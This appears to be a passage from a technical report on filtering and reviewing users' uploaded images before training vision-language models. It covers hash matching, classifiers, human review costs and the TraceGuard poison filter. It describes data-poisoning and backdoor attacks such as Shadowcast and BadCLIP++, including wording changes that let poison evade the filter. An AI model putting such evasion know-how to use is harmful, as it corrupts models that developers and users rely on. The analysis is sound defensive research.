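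This method can't recognise a new image, because no database holds its code. It can also match innocent pictures if the developer sets the threshold too loosely. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes how in 2025 Amazon sent hundreds of thousands of reports about its AI training data to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child abuse material. Amazon said all of them came from hash matching, with a deliberately over-inclusive threshold that gave "a high percentage of false positives". Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, estimates that reports from Amazon's AI division rose from 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. She thinks the company probably sent them automatically, without anyone checking the matches.

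A loose threshold is reasonable for deciding what to leave out of training, since a false match means losing only one picture. It is much less suitable for deciding whom to report. A developer could exclude every loose match from training and, as far as its legal duties allow, have trained staff confirm the doubtful ones before it files a report.

Amazon's images came from external sources, and it couldn't tell NCMEC where they originated, so investigators had nothing to follow up. A chat company usually knows which account sent an image and when, but it can file a useful report only if it runs this filter before removing the account field.

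### Sexual and violent images, and harmful text

Unlike hash matching, which finds copies of known images, a classifier can score new ones. Developers train it on labelled examples of content such as nudity or gore, then exclude images that score above a cut-off they choose. A lower cut-off catches more forbidden images but also more innocent ones.

The harmless images that a filter flags often show bare skin or violence, such as a parent's photograph of a baby's rash or a pupil's history worksheet with a picture of a battlefield. If the filter discards most of these images, the next model will be trained on fewer of the questions people ask about them.

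Text moderation checks the prompt and the reply in a similar way, sometimes with a list of banned words. It most obviously misses text inside the image. Someone might upload a screenshot of a threatening letter with the harmless prompt "What does this mean?" To catch the threat, the developer has to extract the words from the image and moderate them too. Among the published attacks, ImgTrojan is probably the easiest for this filter to catch, because its captions contain hostile instructions in plain words.

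### Metadata, faces and personal details

A phone often stores the time, place and camera model inside the image file. Removing this metadata is the most dependable step, because a program can copy only the pixels into a new file. This doesn't remove location clues visible in the picture itself, such as a street sign in the background.

Faces are harder to filter because a detector has to find each one before the program can blur it, and it may miss a face that is small, turned away or reflected in a window. The program may also mistakenly blur the portrait on a banknote. To find names and addresses, a program first reads the text in the picture and then looks for words and numbers that resemble personal details. Creased paper and handwriting cause errors in reading the text, and the search may miss an unusual name.

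Covering too much can also damage a training example. If the program mistook the £84.20 on the electricity bill for part of an account number, it would put a black box over the amount. The reply would still give the right amount, but the image would no longer show it. Training on many such examples could teach a model to invent numbers. Developers should therefore check after redaction that the image still supports the reply.

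Microsoft's promise to remove metadata and blur faces is still the most specific public account of this step, though the company doesn't give an error rate for the blurring. Its privacy FAQ for the Copilot assistant now lists uploaded files as training data, whereas King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the files' contents in May 2025. Microsoft still excludes pictures shared live through Copilot Vision and all conversations from people who haven't signed in. The second exclusion also keeps out uploads made without an account, which are the hardest to cap.

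### What developers say they apply

EU training summaries allow a rough comparison between companies. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. The table also includes OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Microsoft's FAQ.

| Company | User data in training | Filters it describes |
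|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Includes images | Reduces personal information; measures against illegal content "may include" hash matching, keyword rules and classifiers |
| Google | Includes chats with Gemini Apps | Safety and quality filtering, which "may" cover pornography, violence and child abuse material |
| Anthropic | Lists text only | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content |
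| Microsoft | Includes images and files | Removes metadata and personal details; blurs faces |

Anthropic's entry is surprising because its training setting covers any content in a conversation. The company may have chosen not to train this model on users' images even though its terms allowed it, but an auditor shouldn't assume it will make the same choice for the next model.

According to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI uses its Moderation API and safety classifiers to help keep harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, out of its training data. This filtering applies to training data in general, and OpenAI doesn't say whether user uploads get extra checks.

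The word "may" makes several of these statements hard to use. AIAL criticises such wording in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) because readers can't tell whether a company took the step for a particular model. AIAL also noted on 7 August that xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child abuse material. That criticism concerns an earlier version, since SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has an update dated 12 August.

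In these documents, none of the four companies in the table mentions checking for poisoned examples. That is weak evidence that they don't check, because the European Commission designed the template to cover the removal of illegal content, and poisoned images are usually legal. A photograph of a dashboard warning light, altered as in Shadowcast, would pass every filter described so far.

### Measuring a poison filter

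Two numbers describe how well a filter finds poison. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that it removes, and the clean false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly removes:

recall = poisoned examples removed ÷ all poisoned examples

clean false-positive rate = clean examples removed ÷ all clean examples

A filter that deleted everything would have perfect recall, so the first number means little without the second.

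The simplest option is a filter that many developers already use to improve data quality. It uses CLIP, a public pair of encoders that give matching images and captions similar vectors, and discards the pairs whose vectors are least similar. In Li and colleagues' tests, this removed 97.4% of the poison in an attack that paired false captions with images carrying a visible patch. Against Shadowcast, it removed none of the poison and 5.2% of the clean data. Shadowcast's captions correctly describe what a person sees, and its slight pixel changes rarely lowered the similarity enough to stand out.

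### How TraceGuard works

Li and colleagues start from the observation that one poisoned example rarely changes a model. An attacker therefore can't easily avoid using a group of examples that all push the model the same way. Each example may look normal alone, but the group should leave a pattern across the dataset.

TraceGuard looks for that pattern before training. It uses CLIP's vectors to find each example's ten nearest images and, separately, its ten nearest texts. If an altered image of a teapot has a vector close to those of mug photographs, the texts paired with its nearest images will be about mugs, while its own text is about a teapot. TraceGuard measures such mismatches, and repeated wording, in six ways.

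| Measurement | What the program calculates | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Support from image neighbours | Average similarity between the example's text and the texts of its ten nearest images | Low |
| Support from text neighbours | Average similarity between the example's image and the images of its ten nearest texts | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Difference between the examples reached by going to image neighbours and then text neighbours, and those reached in the opposite order | High |
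| Support gap | How much less alike the example and its neighbours are in one medium than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset containing the example's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | Improvement in support from image neighbours after deleting one phrase | High |

Different measurements detect different attacks. At a setting that flags 5% of clean data, neighbour disagreement detected 90% of the Shadowcast attack's images, while phrase frequency detected 2%. For a backdoor triggered by a word in the text, phrase frequency detected 100% and neighbour disagreement 9%.

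TraceGuard therefore builds five rankings from the six measurements and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It chooses one ranking whose leading examples also do well in the others, then decides how far down to cut. For any group of suspicious examples, it calculates:

contrast = average count inside the group − average count outside it

It tries cut-offs from 1% to 70% of the dataset. It then picks the fraction *p* that maximises *p* × (contrast − 2) among those with a contrast of at least 1. This favours large groups only when they stand out clearly from the rest.

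TraceGuard's last step can change which examples are flagged. If many suspicious examples share a phrase that is rare elsewhere, TraceGuard can instead flag all the examples that contain it. If the values in a ranking fall sharply after a small group at the top, it can keep only that group. On MP-Nav, an attack that teaches a model to confuse two concepts, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the loss of clean data from 20.1% to 4.4%.

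The developer doesn't need to know which attack was used or how much of the data is poisoned. The steps that Li and colleagues timed took roughly 30 to 54 minutes in total for datasets of about 100,000 examples, so computing time is unlikely to stop developers from filtering.

TraceGuard needs the finished text. In the pipeline that handled the electricity bill, the developer filtered the upload before pairing the image with a new reply. That reply might complete a Shadowcast pair, as described earlier, so a developer would have to run TraceGuard after pairing.

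### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with similarity scoring and two other filters on 19 attacks. VDC had the highest average recall of the three alternatives to TraceGuard. It uses a vision-language model to look for disagreement between the picture and the text. Each cell below gives recall first and the clean false-positive rate second.

| Attack | Similarity scoring | VDC | TraceGuard |
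|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| *CBV* | 7.6% / 4.9% | 8.0% / 10.6% | 90.0% / 5.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% / 4.1% | 93.8% / 31.1% | 91.3% / 4.1% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

Only nine of the 19 attacks involve fine-tuning a vision-language model, which is what a developer does with uploads. On those nine, TraceGuard averages 97.9% recall and removes 6.3% of clean data. VDC's recall drops to 22.7%, so the older filter looks even weaker for filtering uploads than its overall average suggests.

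Removing most of the poison usually stopped the attack. After training on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases. Shadowcast's success rate fell from 97% to almost zero.

TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons CLIP-style models through their training captions. It removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack still worked 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example cut the attack's success rate to 1.6%. The few examples TraceGuard missed were therefore enough for the attack to work, so developers can't use a filter's recall alone to judge whether a model is safe.

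TraceGuard found most of the *CBV* images, but the test doesn't show that it would stop a working version of the attack. Before any filtering, the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time in this study, far below the 84% to 88% that its inventors reported.

Filtering against Shadowcast also lowered the model's accuracy on clean test images by about 19 points. Accuracy fell about as far when the researchers deleted only the poisoned examples, so the loss of clean data wasn't the main cause. The poisoned examples had correct captions, so perhaps they had also taught the model to recognise their subject.

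### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard can miss small amounts of poisoned data. Li and colleagues varied the share of poison from BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP-style models. TraceGuard found all the poison at 20%, but none at the four rates they tested between zero and 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. In the main comparison, however, it found every BadCLIP++ example when they made up only about 0.3% of the dataset. The low rate therefore can't fully explain the misses. The other data in the set probably matters too, and a developer can't tell in advance whether TraceGuard will catch a small amount of poison.

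TraceGuard's results were similarly uneven when the researchers mixed attacks. In a dataset with four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poisoned examples from three of them but less than 1% of those from BadCLIP++. When the dataset had only BadCLIP++ and one other attack, it found all the BadCLIP++ examples but only about 5% of the other attack's.

Attackers who know how the filter works can sometimes avoid it. For the backdoor triggered by a word, using two versions of the target wording cut recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. The same change didn't help two other attacks against TraceGuard. Combining four versions of the wording with altered images reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success before any filtering from 87% to 8%.

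An attacker's uploads may produce varied wording without any extra effort, because a chat model rarely gives the same answer twice. Two of the six measurements depend on phrases, so they could be less useful on conversation logs than on the captions in many of these tests. The CLIP text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, far fewer than many chat replies contain.

Neighbour comparisons could miss poisoned images in small topics. In the balanced sample described earlier, an attacker supplied half the images in one topic, so many of a poisoned image's ten neighbours would also be poisoned, and their texts would agree with its own. A per-account cap would help by leaving each poisoned image with mostly unpoisoned neighbours.

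A filter's recall also depends on its encoder. Li and colleagues replaced their usual version of CLIP with four alternatives. On Shadowcast, recall fell to 2% or 3% with two of them and stayed at 100% with the other two, but with one of those the filter also removed half the clean data. Developers should test a poison filter with their own encoder and data, on planted examples from several attacks, before trusting the published averages.

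The most worrying result for user uploads is that TraceGuard removed more unpoisoned examples when a dataset mixed several sources. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets, but 20% when Li and colleagues combined equal numbers of clean examples from four sources. This is partly because TraceGuard always removes something. If no cut-off separates a suspicious group well enough, it uses the smallest cut-off, which is 1% of the dataset. User uploads include homework, receipts, holiday photographs and screenshots, so they probably resemble the mixed dataset more than any single-source one.

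### Ten poisoned images in 100,000

These error rates matter more when poison is rare. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 uploads in a training set are poisoned, as in the uniform sample described earlier. At its average rates, TraceGuard would remove nearly all of the 10 poisoned images (98.4%) and about 5,380 of the 99,990 clean ones (5.38%). Fewer than 0.2% of the removed images would be poisoned.

In general, if *r* is the share of the dataset that is poisoned, *R* the recall and *F* the clean false-positive rate, then:

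poisoned share of removals = *rR* ÷ (*rR* + (1 − *r*)*F*)

| Filter performance | Poisoned images in 100,000 | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Poisoned share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard's averages | 10 | 10 | 5,380 | 0.18% |
| TraceGuard's averages | 100 | 98 | 5,375 | 1.8% |
| TraceGuard's averages | 1,000 | 984 | 5,326 | 16% |
| Same recall, 20% of clean data removed | 10 | 10 | 19,998 | 0.05% |
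| VDC's averages | 10 | 5 | 23,038 | 0.02% |

Poisoned images would make up half the removals only if about 5.2% of the dataset were poisoned. That would be more than 5,000 images, many times as many as most of the published attacks needed.

The filter can still be useful even if few of the images it removes are poisoned. A developer with 100 million uploads can easily replace 5,380 images, and may accept losing them to remove 10 poisoned ones. Treating removal as evidence against the people who uploaded the images would be a serious mistake, since more than 99.8% of the removed images would not be poisoned. Li and colleagues also warn against treating removal as proof of bad intent. To close accounts or report users, a developer would need much stronger evidence, such as many related images from connected accounts.

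The benefit of filtering also depends on what the developer has already done. Ten poisoned images are too few for the Shadowcast attack to work, so removing them may change little. In the balanced sample without a cap, about 100 poisoned images got through, and removing 98 could stop the attack. But if the filter missed them all, as it did with BadCLIP++ at several rates, all of them would remain. A cap of one image per account would have left about one, even if the filter missed it.

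### Whose images the filters remove

The 5,380 lost images would tend to be ones that differ from the majority, because TraceGuard looks for unusual relationships between pictures and text. In the clean mixed dataset, where each source supplied the same number of examples, it removed 5.7% of the examples from one part of COCO and 41.4% of those from CC3M, a collection of web images and captions.

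Automatic filtering is likely to remove more of the uploads from people who write in less common languages. CLIP learned mainly from English captions, so its vectors for Welsh or Amharic text are less reliable, and the neighbours found with them may look mismatched. People with unusual interests may also lose uploads, because their pictures may have no close neighbours. A clinic or small business that uses the same wording on every upload could trigger the phrase measurements, particularly if few other users write that way.

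Ordinary filters also affect some users more than others. Sexual-content classifiers may discard photographs of skin conditions, and text moderation may remove questions from people trying to understand abuse they have suffered. When a developer applies all these filters, the losses add up, and the next model may become worse at helping the people whose data was removed.

Before deleting anything, a developer should therefore compare removal rates across languages, topics and types of image. Running TraceGuard separately on each type might also help. CC3M lost 5% of its examples when Li and colleagues filtered it alone, compared with 41.4% in the mixture. They didn't test this on uploads, and if the data is split, an attacker's uploads could make up a large share of one small group.

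The developer can make up for some losses by drawing more uploads from the affected group and filtering those too. This works for receipts, because a chat company may have millions of them. But if the pool had only 2,000 uploads in a particular language, filtering at CC3M's rate would remove 828, and there would be no others to replace them.

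## Reviewing images by hand

Automatic filters can't reliably tell whether a reply is true, and they discard thousands of clean uploads to catch a few poisoned ones. A developer might therefore want people to look at every image. Checking everything that users send to a major chat product would take hundreds of thousands of reviewers. Checking a training set of 100,000 images would take about 833 hours, which a large company could easily manage, but reviewers would probably still miss most of the poisoned images that look like ordinary photographs.

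### How many images people upload

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a count of images uploaded to ChatGPT, so any figure is an estimate. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview with an OpenAI product head, gives 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. The best figures for messages are older. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, about 700 million weekly users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* (2025) gives almost the same number of daily messages for November 2025, when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That is 3.1 to 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would now send roughly 4 billion messages a day.

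It is harder to say how many of those messages include an image. Each month, OpenAI sorts a sample of a million consumer messages by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that images and other media accounted for 8.8% of the sampled messages in September 2026, up from 2.0% in July 2024. The sample excludes users who opted out of training, so it roughly matches the group whose uploads OpenAI may use.

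However, this category is a poor measure of uploads. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes it as generating, analyzing and retrieving media, so it includes requests to draw a picture from scratch. It probably also misses many uploads, because the model that classifies messages gives each one a single label and could put a photographed homework problem under tutoring.

The number of images ChatGPT generates gives a rough check on the number people upload. ChatGPT generates 1.5 billion images a week, or about 214 million a day, according to IT之家. In November 2025, OpenAI listed the six most popular uses of ChatGPT, with uploading an image first and generating one fourth. If that order still holds, and if OpenAI ranked the uses by number of images, people upload more than 214 million images a day. Both conditions are doubtful, because OpenAI released a new image generator in April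 2026 and the ranking may have counted users instead of images.

The calculation below assumes that users upload 200 million images a day, or one for every 20 messages, with a low case of 40 million and a high case of 400 million. It counts one image per message, although OpenAI lets users add several to a conversation. Other products probably receive uploads on a similar scale. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 38% of school requests to its assistant include an attachment, though some will be documents.

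### The staff needed to see everything

The chat companies don't appear to publish how long a reviewer spends on each image either. The time depends on the task. Ten seconds might be enough to notice nudity or a tomato labelled "moonfruit". Reading the question and the reply as well might take 30 seconds, and checking a calculation or a piece of code could easily take two minutes.

Many uploads need the slower kind of review. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts et al., 2026) studied 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in August and September 2024. About 74% of them required more than one ability, such as reading text in the picture and then reasoning about it. The tasks included fixing errors in code, classifying structural defects in a building and explaining a literary quotation. Few reviewers could check all of these, so a developer would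 have to send different uploads to different specialists.

Suppose a reviewer looks at images for six hours a day, 220 days a year. That is 1,320 hours a year, while uploads arrive on all 365 days.

staff = uploads per day × 365 × seconds per image ÷ (3,600 × 1,320)

| Uploads per day | 10 seconds each | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 31,000 | 92,000 | 369,000 |
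| 200 million | 154,000 | 461,000 | 1.8 million |
| 400 million | 307,000 | 922,000 | 3.7 million |

The middle case needs 461,000 people, before counting managers or second opinions. At an assumed $10 per hour of reviewing, it would cost about $6 billion a year. The estimates of uploads and review time are rough, but even the lowest estimates together give 31,000 people.

But a developer doesn't have to review images that it won't train on. Reviewing 100,000 images at 30 seconds each takes 833 hours and costs about $8,300 at the same rate. Ten people could finish in three weeks. Much larger sets are still manageable. If uploads made up 10 million of GPT-6 Astra's billion or more training images, 63 reviewers could check all the uploads in a year.

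### The chance of finding ten poisoned images

A developer could save time by reviewing a random sample. Suppose a training set of *N* = 100,000 images contains *K* = 10 poisoned ones, the average under uniform sampling in the earlier example, and the developer draws *n* images to review. The chance that the sample contains no poison is the number of possible samples made up entirely of clean images, divided by the number of all possible samples:

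chance of drawing none = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The approximation treats each poisoned image as having a separate chance *n*/*N* of selection. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so:

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*K*)) = 100,000 × (1 − 0.741) ≈ 26,000

That is about a quarter of the dataset and 216 hours of work. A more typical audit of 1,000 images would take about eight hours but have less than a 10% chance of including any of the ten.

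Drawing a poisoned image only helps if the reviewer recognises it. If a reviewer recognises each one with probability *q*, the formula becomes:

chance of finding none ≈ (1 − *qn*/*N*)^*K*

Suppose *q* is one in ten and the developer pays for the 833 hours reviewers need to look at all 100,000 images. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

| Images reviewed | Hours | Chance of finding at least one if reviewers recognise all poison | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in ten |
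|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 26,000 | 217 | 95% | 75% | 23% |
| 50,000 | 417 | 99.9% | 94% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 833 | 100% | 99.9% | 65% |

Reviewers would need to recognise about 26% of the poisoned images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a full review. Three separate reviews by people who each recognise one in ten would also give a 95% chance, and would take 2,500 hours. This works only if the second and third reviewers notice images that the first one missed, which they won't if the alteration is invisible to everyone.

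The 35% figure is also based on the assumption that reviewers have the same small chance of recognising each poisoned image. But an attacker's images will often be of one kind, so reviewers may recognise nearly all of them or nearly none. Suppose one attack in ten uses images that look wrong to a person, and the rest use images that look normal. Reviewers would still recognise one poisoned image in ten on average, but they would miss 90% of the attacks.

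Finding one poisoned image is much easier than removing them all. If 100 of the 100,000 images were poisoned, reviewers who recognised one in ten would almost certainly find some but miss about 90, which could still be enough for an attack like Shadowcast. A discovery should therefore prompt a search for related images and accounts. Reviewers would also flag some clean images by mistake, and wrongly flagging just 1% of them would mean about 1,000 false accusations.

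### Why people don't recognise the poison

No published study appears to measure how often reviewers recognise poisoned images among user uploads. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the real rate surely varies by attack. Almost anyone would reject a picture of a tomato labelled "moonfruit", and the hostile captions in ImgTrojan would stand out to someone who read them. A reviewer could also notice the small second picture that Lin and colleagues placed in the corner of each poisoned image, although some harmless screenshots look similar.

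Shadowcast's faint pixel changes are much harder to spot. A reviewer might see them by comparing the altered photograph with the original, but has only the upload. Phone photographs already contain grain and compression marks, and a faint pattern could easily be mistaken for either.

The text doesn't help, because the caption on the altered photograph of Joe Biden is correct. However carefully reviewers compare the caption with the photograph, they will find that the two match and approve the example.

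A reviewer may not see the same image that the model is trained on. The pipeline shrinks a photograph for training, but the review tool might load the original and shrink it by a different method to fit a laptop screen. Some methods average each group of neighbouring pixels, while a cruder one might keep every second pixel in each direction and discard the other three quarters. A picture can then look normal at full size but different after the crude method, because the pixels that remain were hidden among the ones it discarded.

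A developer can fix this by saving the exact pixels the model will receive and showing them to the reviewer, enlarged if necessary. A program could also shrink the original by averaging and compare the result with the saved copy, which would reveal large differences without anyone looking. Neither step makes Shadowcast visible, since a reviewer can be shown an image containing its small changes and still miss them.

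Poisoned images are also so rare that a reviewer's attention is likely to slip. If 10 in 100,000 uploads are poisoned, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each upload would see a poisoned one about every 83 hours, which is nearly three working weeks at six hours a day.

A developer can measure *q* by planting test images. For example, it could make 100 poisoned examples using several published methods, mix them into the reviewers' normal work, and remove them all before training. If the reviewers found ten, the estimate of *q* would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 18%. The developer should report the rate for each attack separately, because an average could hide a rate of zero for invisible attacks.

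### Strangers looking at private photographs

Reviewing images by hand exposes them to strangers. If 5% of uploads show something private, such as a medical letter or an undressed person, reviewers will see about 1,300 private images in an audit of 26,000 and 5,000 in a full review of 100,000.

King and colleagues warn that the back-and-forth of a chat can lead people to reveal more than they would in a form or search query. The six companies' policies allow training on such sensitive information, including health and biometric data. King repeated the warning in Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, adding that it applies even to information in a separate uploaded file. Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats, so a reviewer could see photographs that children took as well as photographs of children.

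Google removes the link to a user's account before outside reviewers see an image. This hides the account name, but a photograph can still identify its owner through a face, an address on an envelope or a reflection in a mirror. A reviewer who lives in the same town might recognise the person without any of these.

Review can also create new copies of the images. The 53 ChatGPT images that OpenAI's agents posted online came from data that the company was already using for training and evaluation. Giving the same images to a contractor would add more people and computers that could leak them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the images on its own servers, blocking downloads and recording who opened each one, although a reviewer could still photograph the screen.

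Ye and colleagues show that a company can learn a lot about users' conversations and images without looking at them. An automated system first removed names, contact details and other personal information from the conversations. A language model then summarized what the user wanted and the image, in up to 50 words each, and the researchers sorted the conversations using only these summaries. For 200 sessions, they compared labels based on the summaries with labels based on the original conversations, and found that the summaries worked about as well. OpenAI also uses a model to produce its monthly statistics, and no person reads the messages. At 30 seconds each, reading that million-message sample would take people about 8,300 hours a month.

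Summaries suit questions such as which topics the pool contains. They could also reveal the moonfruit attack if they mentioned both the tomato and the strange name. But they would be close to useless against Shadowcast. A summary that correctly named Biden would match the caption. If the altered pixels caused the summarising model to name Donald Trump instead, the mismatch would be a valuable clue, but a reviewer who couldn't open the photograph couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

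Reviewers don't always need to see the image. Two annotators working with Ye and colleagues judged that only about 60 of another 200 Copilot sessions needed an image, and that in the rest the user could reasonably have typed the request. For a screenshot of code or a paragraph to translate, a program could extract the text and show the reviewer only that. Someone would still need to check a small sample of the screenshots for extraction errors.

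### Reviewers and abusive material

OpenAI compares uploads with known images of child abuse and looks for new ones with a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. OpenAI says its Child Safety Team reports every instance it finds. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent NCMEC 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content from January to June 2026, or about 700 pieces a day. These totals may count the same image more than once, because OpenAI can report a user or item several times and sends follow-up reports about serious cases.

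OpenAI's totals don't show how many of these items a person viewed. Looking at each for 30 seconds would take about 1,050 hours in half a year, or little more than one and a half full-time jobs. The burden is much greater than those hours suggest, though. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would see about 57 items every working day, and a company has to plan for the harm to them as well as the time.

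Amazon sent mass reports in 2025 without checking the matches by hand, and many were false positives. Checking them would have spared investigators many useless reports, but staff would have had to look at a huge amount of real abuse.

People who review ordinary training data shouldn't have to make these decisions. Hash matching filters out only known images, so reviewers may still see new ones. A review tool can show doubtful images small, blurred and in greyscale at first, and include a button that sends an image to the specialist team without opening it fully. The company can also limit daily hours on difficult material, pay for counselling and let people stop doing this work without losing their jobs. These measures make review slower and more expensive, so a budget based on 30 seconds an image would be too low.

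### Hiding faces and judging the image

Hiding personal details in an image protects the person who uploaded it but often makes the image harder to review. If a program blurs Biden's face, reviewers can't check that the caption names the right man. A photograph of a child's infected eye is useless with the eyes covered, and a black box over a customer number might hide the only evidence that a reply copied the number wrongly.

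Developers usually show the reviewer the same version of an image that the model will train on. If the developer blurs faces before training, the reviewer doesn't need to see them. The reviewer then rejects any reply that depends on a blurred face, because the training image no longer supports it. Blurring can also destroy a pattern that an attacker placed on the face, but not one elsewhere in the picture.

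This doesn't work for images that the developer wants to keep uncovered, such as photographs of skin conditions. A small group of employees could review those and record a reason each time they open an original. Everyone else could work from a crop that shows the rash but not the face. Cropping weakens security, because a reviewer who sees only the rash can't notice that fifty supposed patients have the same curtain behind them.

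### Where reviewers are most useful

People are good at recognising a repeated background, such as the same curtain in fifty photographs. A reviewer who sees the photographs separately, over several weeks, will probably approve every one. If a program groups similar images on one screen, the reviewer can see that they have the same background, arrived in the same week and came from accounts opened on the same day. Invisible changes to the pixels don't hide this repetition.

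Reviewing only the 5,390 or so images that TraceGuard would flag in the 100,000-image example would take 45 hours, compared with 833 for the full set. But reviewers shouldn't restore every flagged image that looks normal. If they recognise only one in ten poisoned images, they would restore nine of every ten that the filter caught. They can judge groups of uploads better than single images. For example, they might recognise that a set of almost identical questions comes from a veterinary clinic with a standard form, and recommend changing the filter so it stops removing that clinic's uploads.

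Small samples are enough to measure common errors. Ye and colleagues estimated from 200 sessions that 30% of the tasks needed an image, and a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. A developer could use the same approach to check its face blurring. If reviewers found a visible face in 20 of 1,000 supposedly blurred photographs, the failure rate would be about 2%, and a set of 100,000 such photographs would contain roughly 2,000 failures. The developer could then adjust the detector and take a new sample.

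A clean sample is much weaker evidence against rare problems. If reviewers look at 200 images and find no poison, the true share of poisoned images could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 in 100,000, even if the reviewers would have recognised every one.

Reviewers can also notice problems that nobody designed a filter to find. A new phone app might save photographs with the colours reversed, or a change to the pipeline might attach each reply to the previous user's picture. Reviewers need to look at about 300 images, which takes two and a half hours, to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of images. For a problem that affects one image in a thousand, they need about 3,000 images and 25 hours. A developer has time to repeat this review for every new training set. Reviewers can report unexpected problems only if they have a place to describe what looked strange and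 aren't limited to a list of known faults.

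## Choosing the replies and votes to learn from

After filtering and review, the developer needs a reply for each remaining upload. It can keep the logged reply, have another model write a new one, or pay a person to write one. It can also train on votes and thumbs ratings, which teach the model to prefer some replies to others. Ratings give an uploader a second way to influence the model, and in one experiment on text models they were enough to plant false claims.

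### Three ways to get a reply

The table compares the three sources for 100,000 uploads, with rough estimates of cost. A regenerated reply uses about 2,000 tokens, including the image, at an assumed $10 per million. A person takes five minutes at an assumed $30 an hour.

| | Logged reply | Regenerated reply | Human-written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | The original model, which the uploader's prompt can steer | The new model; the uploader still chooses the image and usually the question | The writer, following the developer's instructions |
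| Errors that carry over | The original model's mistakes and anything the uploader steered it to write | The new model's mistakes and false information in the picture | The writer's mistakes and false information in the picture |
| Cost for 100,000 | Almost nothing | About $2,000 | About $250,000 and 8,300 hours |

LLaVA-NeXT used regenerated replies for its demo uploads, and most developers could afford to do the same at these prices. They could then use human writers only for subjects where models often fail or where a mistake could hurt someone.

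Regenerating a reply removes the uploader's influence only if the new model doesn't see the messages that steered the original. If the friends' earlier message about "moonfruit" is still in the conversation, the new model may use the name too. The developer could send only the image and the last question, but many last questions make no sense alone ("And the one on the left?"). The developer would have to drop those or have a model rewrite them as complete questions.

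### When the picture misleads the new writer

The image still goes to whoever writes the new reply. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a medicine box so that the printed dose is ten times too high, then asks how much to take. The original model, a new model and a hurried person might all copy the false dose. A person who checked the official leaflet would catch the error, but five minutes may not be enough time to check. A model may also follow instructions written in the image, which a person would usually ignore.

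Paying for better replies doesn't protect against poisoning through invisible changes to images. As described earlier, a new model that reads an altered photograph correctly can complete a Shadowcast pair. A human writer is even more likely to complete one, because people don't see the alteration.

Comparing the old and new replies could help the developer find an attacker's images. For Shadowcast's altered photograph of Joe Biden, the logged reply might name Donald Trump and the new one Biden. But the electricity bill, which the developer wants to keep, also has a wrong old reply and a right new one. Looking for repeated errors may separate the two cases, because an attacker's images all produce the same confusion, while misread bills produce many different wrong amounts.

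A model can also repeat a mistake without anyone having tampered with the images, for example if it often confuses one mushroom with another. The developer can then teach it the difference with photographs from a trusted collection instead of the uploaded ones, which avoids training on any pattern hidden in the uploaded pixels. This works for mushrooms and politicians, but there may be no trusted collection for a rare machine part.

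### How a rating changes the model

A rating applies only to the reply the user saw. A developer who regenerates the reply can't carry over the old thumbs-up, so training on ratings usually means training on logged text.

For an arena vote, the developer has an image, a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. A common way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Jian and Yang give its loss for a model that takes images:

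loss = −log σ(*βm*)

*m* = log [π(*y*⁺ | *I*, *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *I*, *x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻ | *I*, *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻ | *I*, *x*)]

Here:

- *I* is the image and *x* is the prompt.
- *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ is the rejected one.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy saved before this training began.
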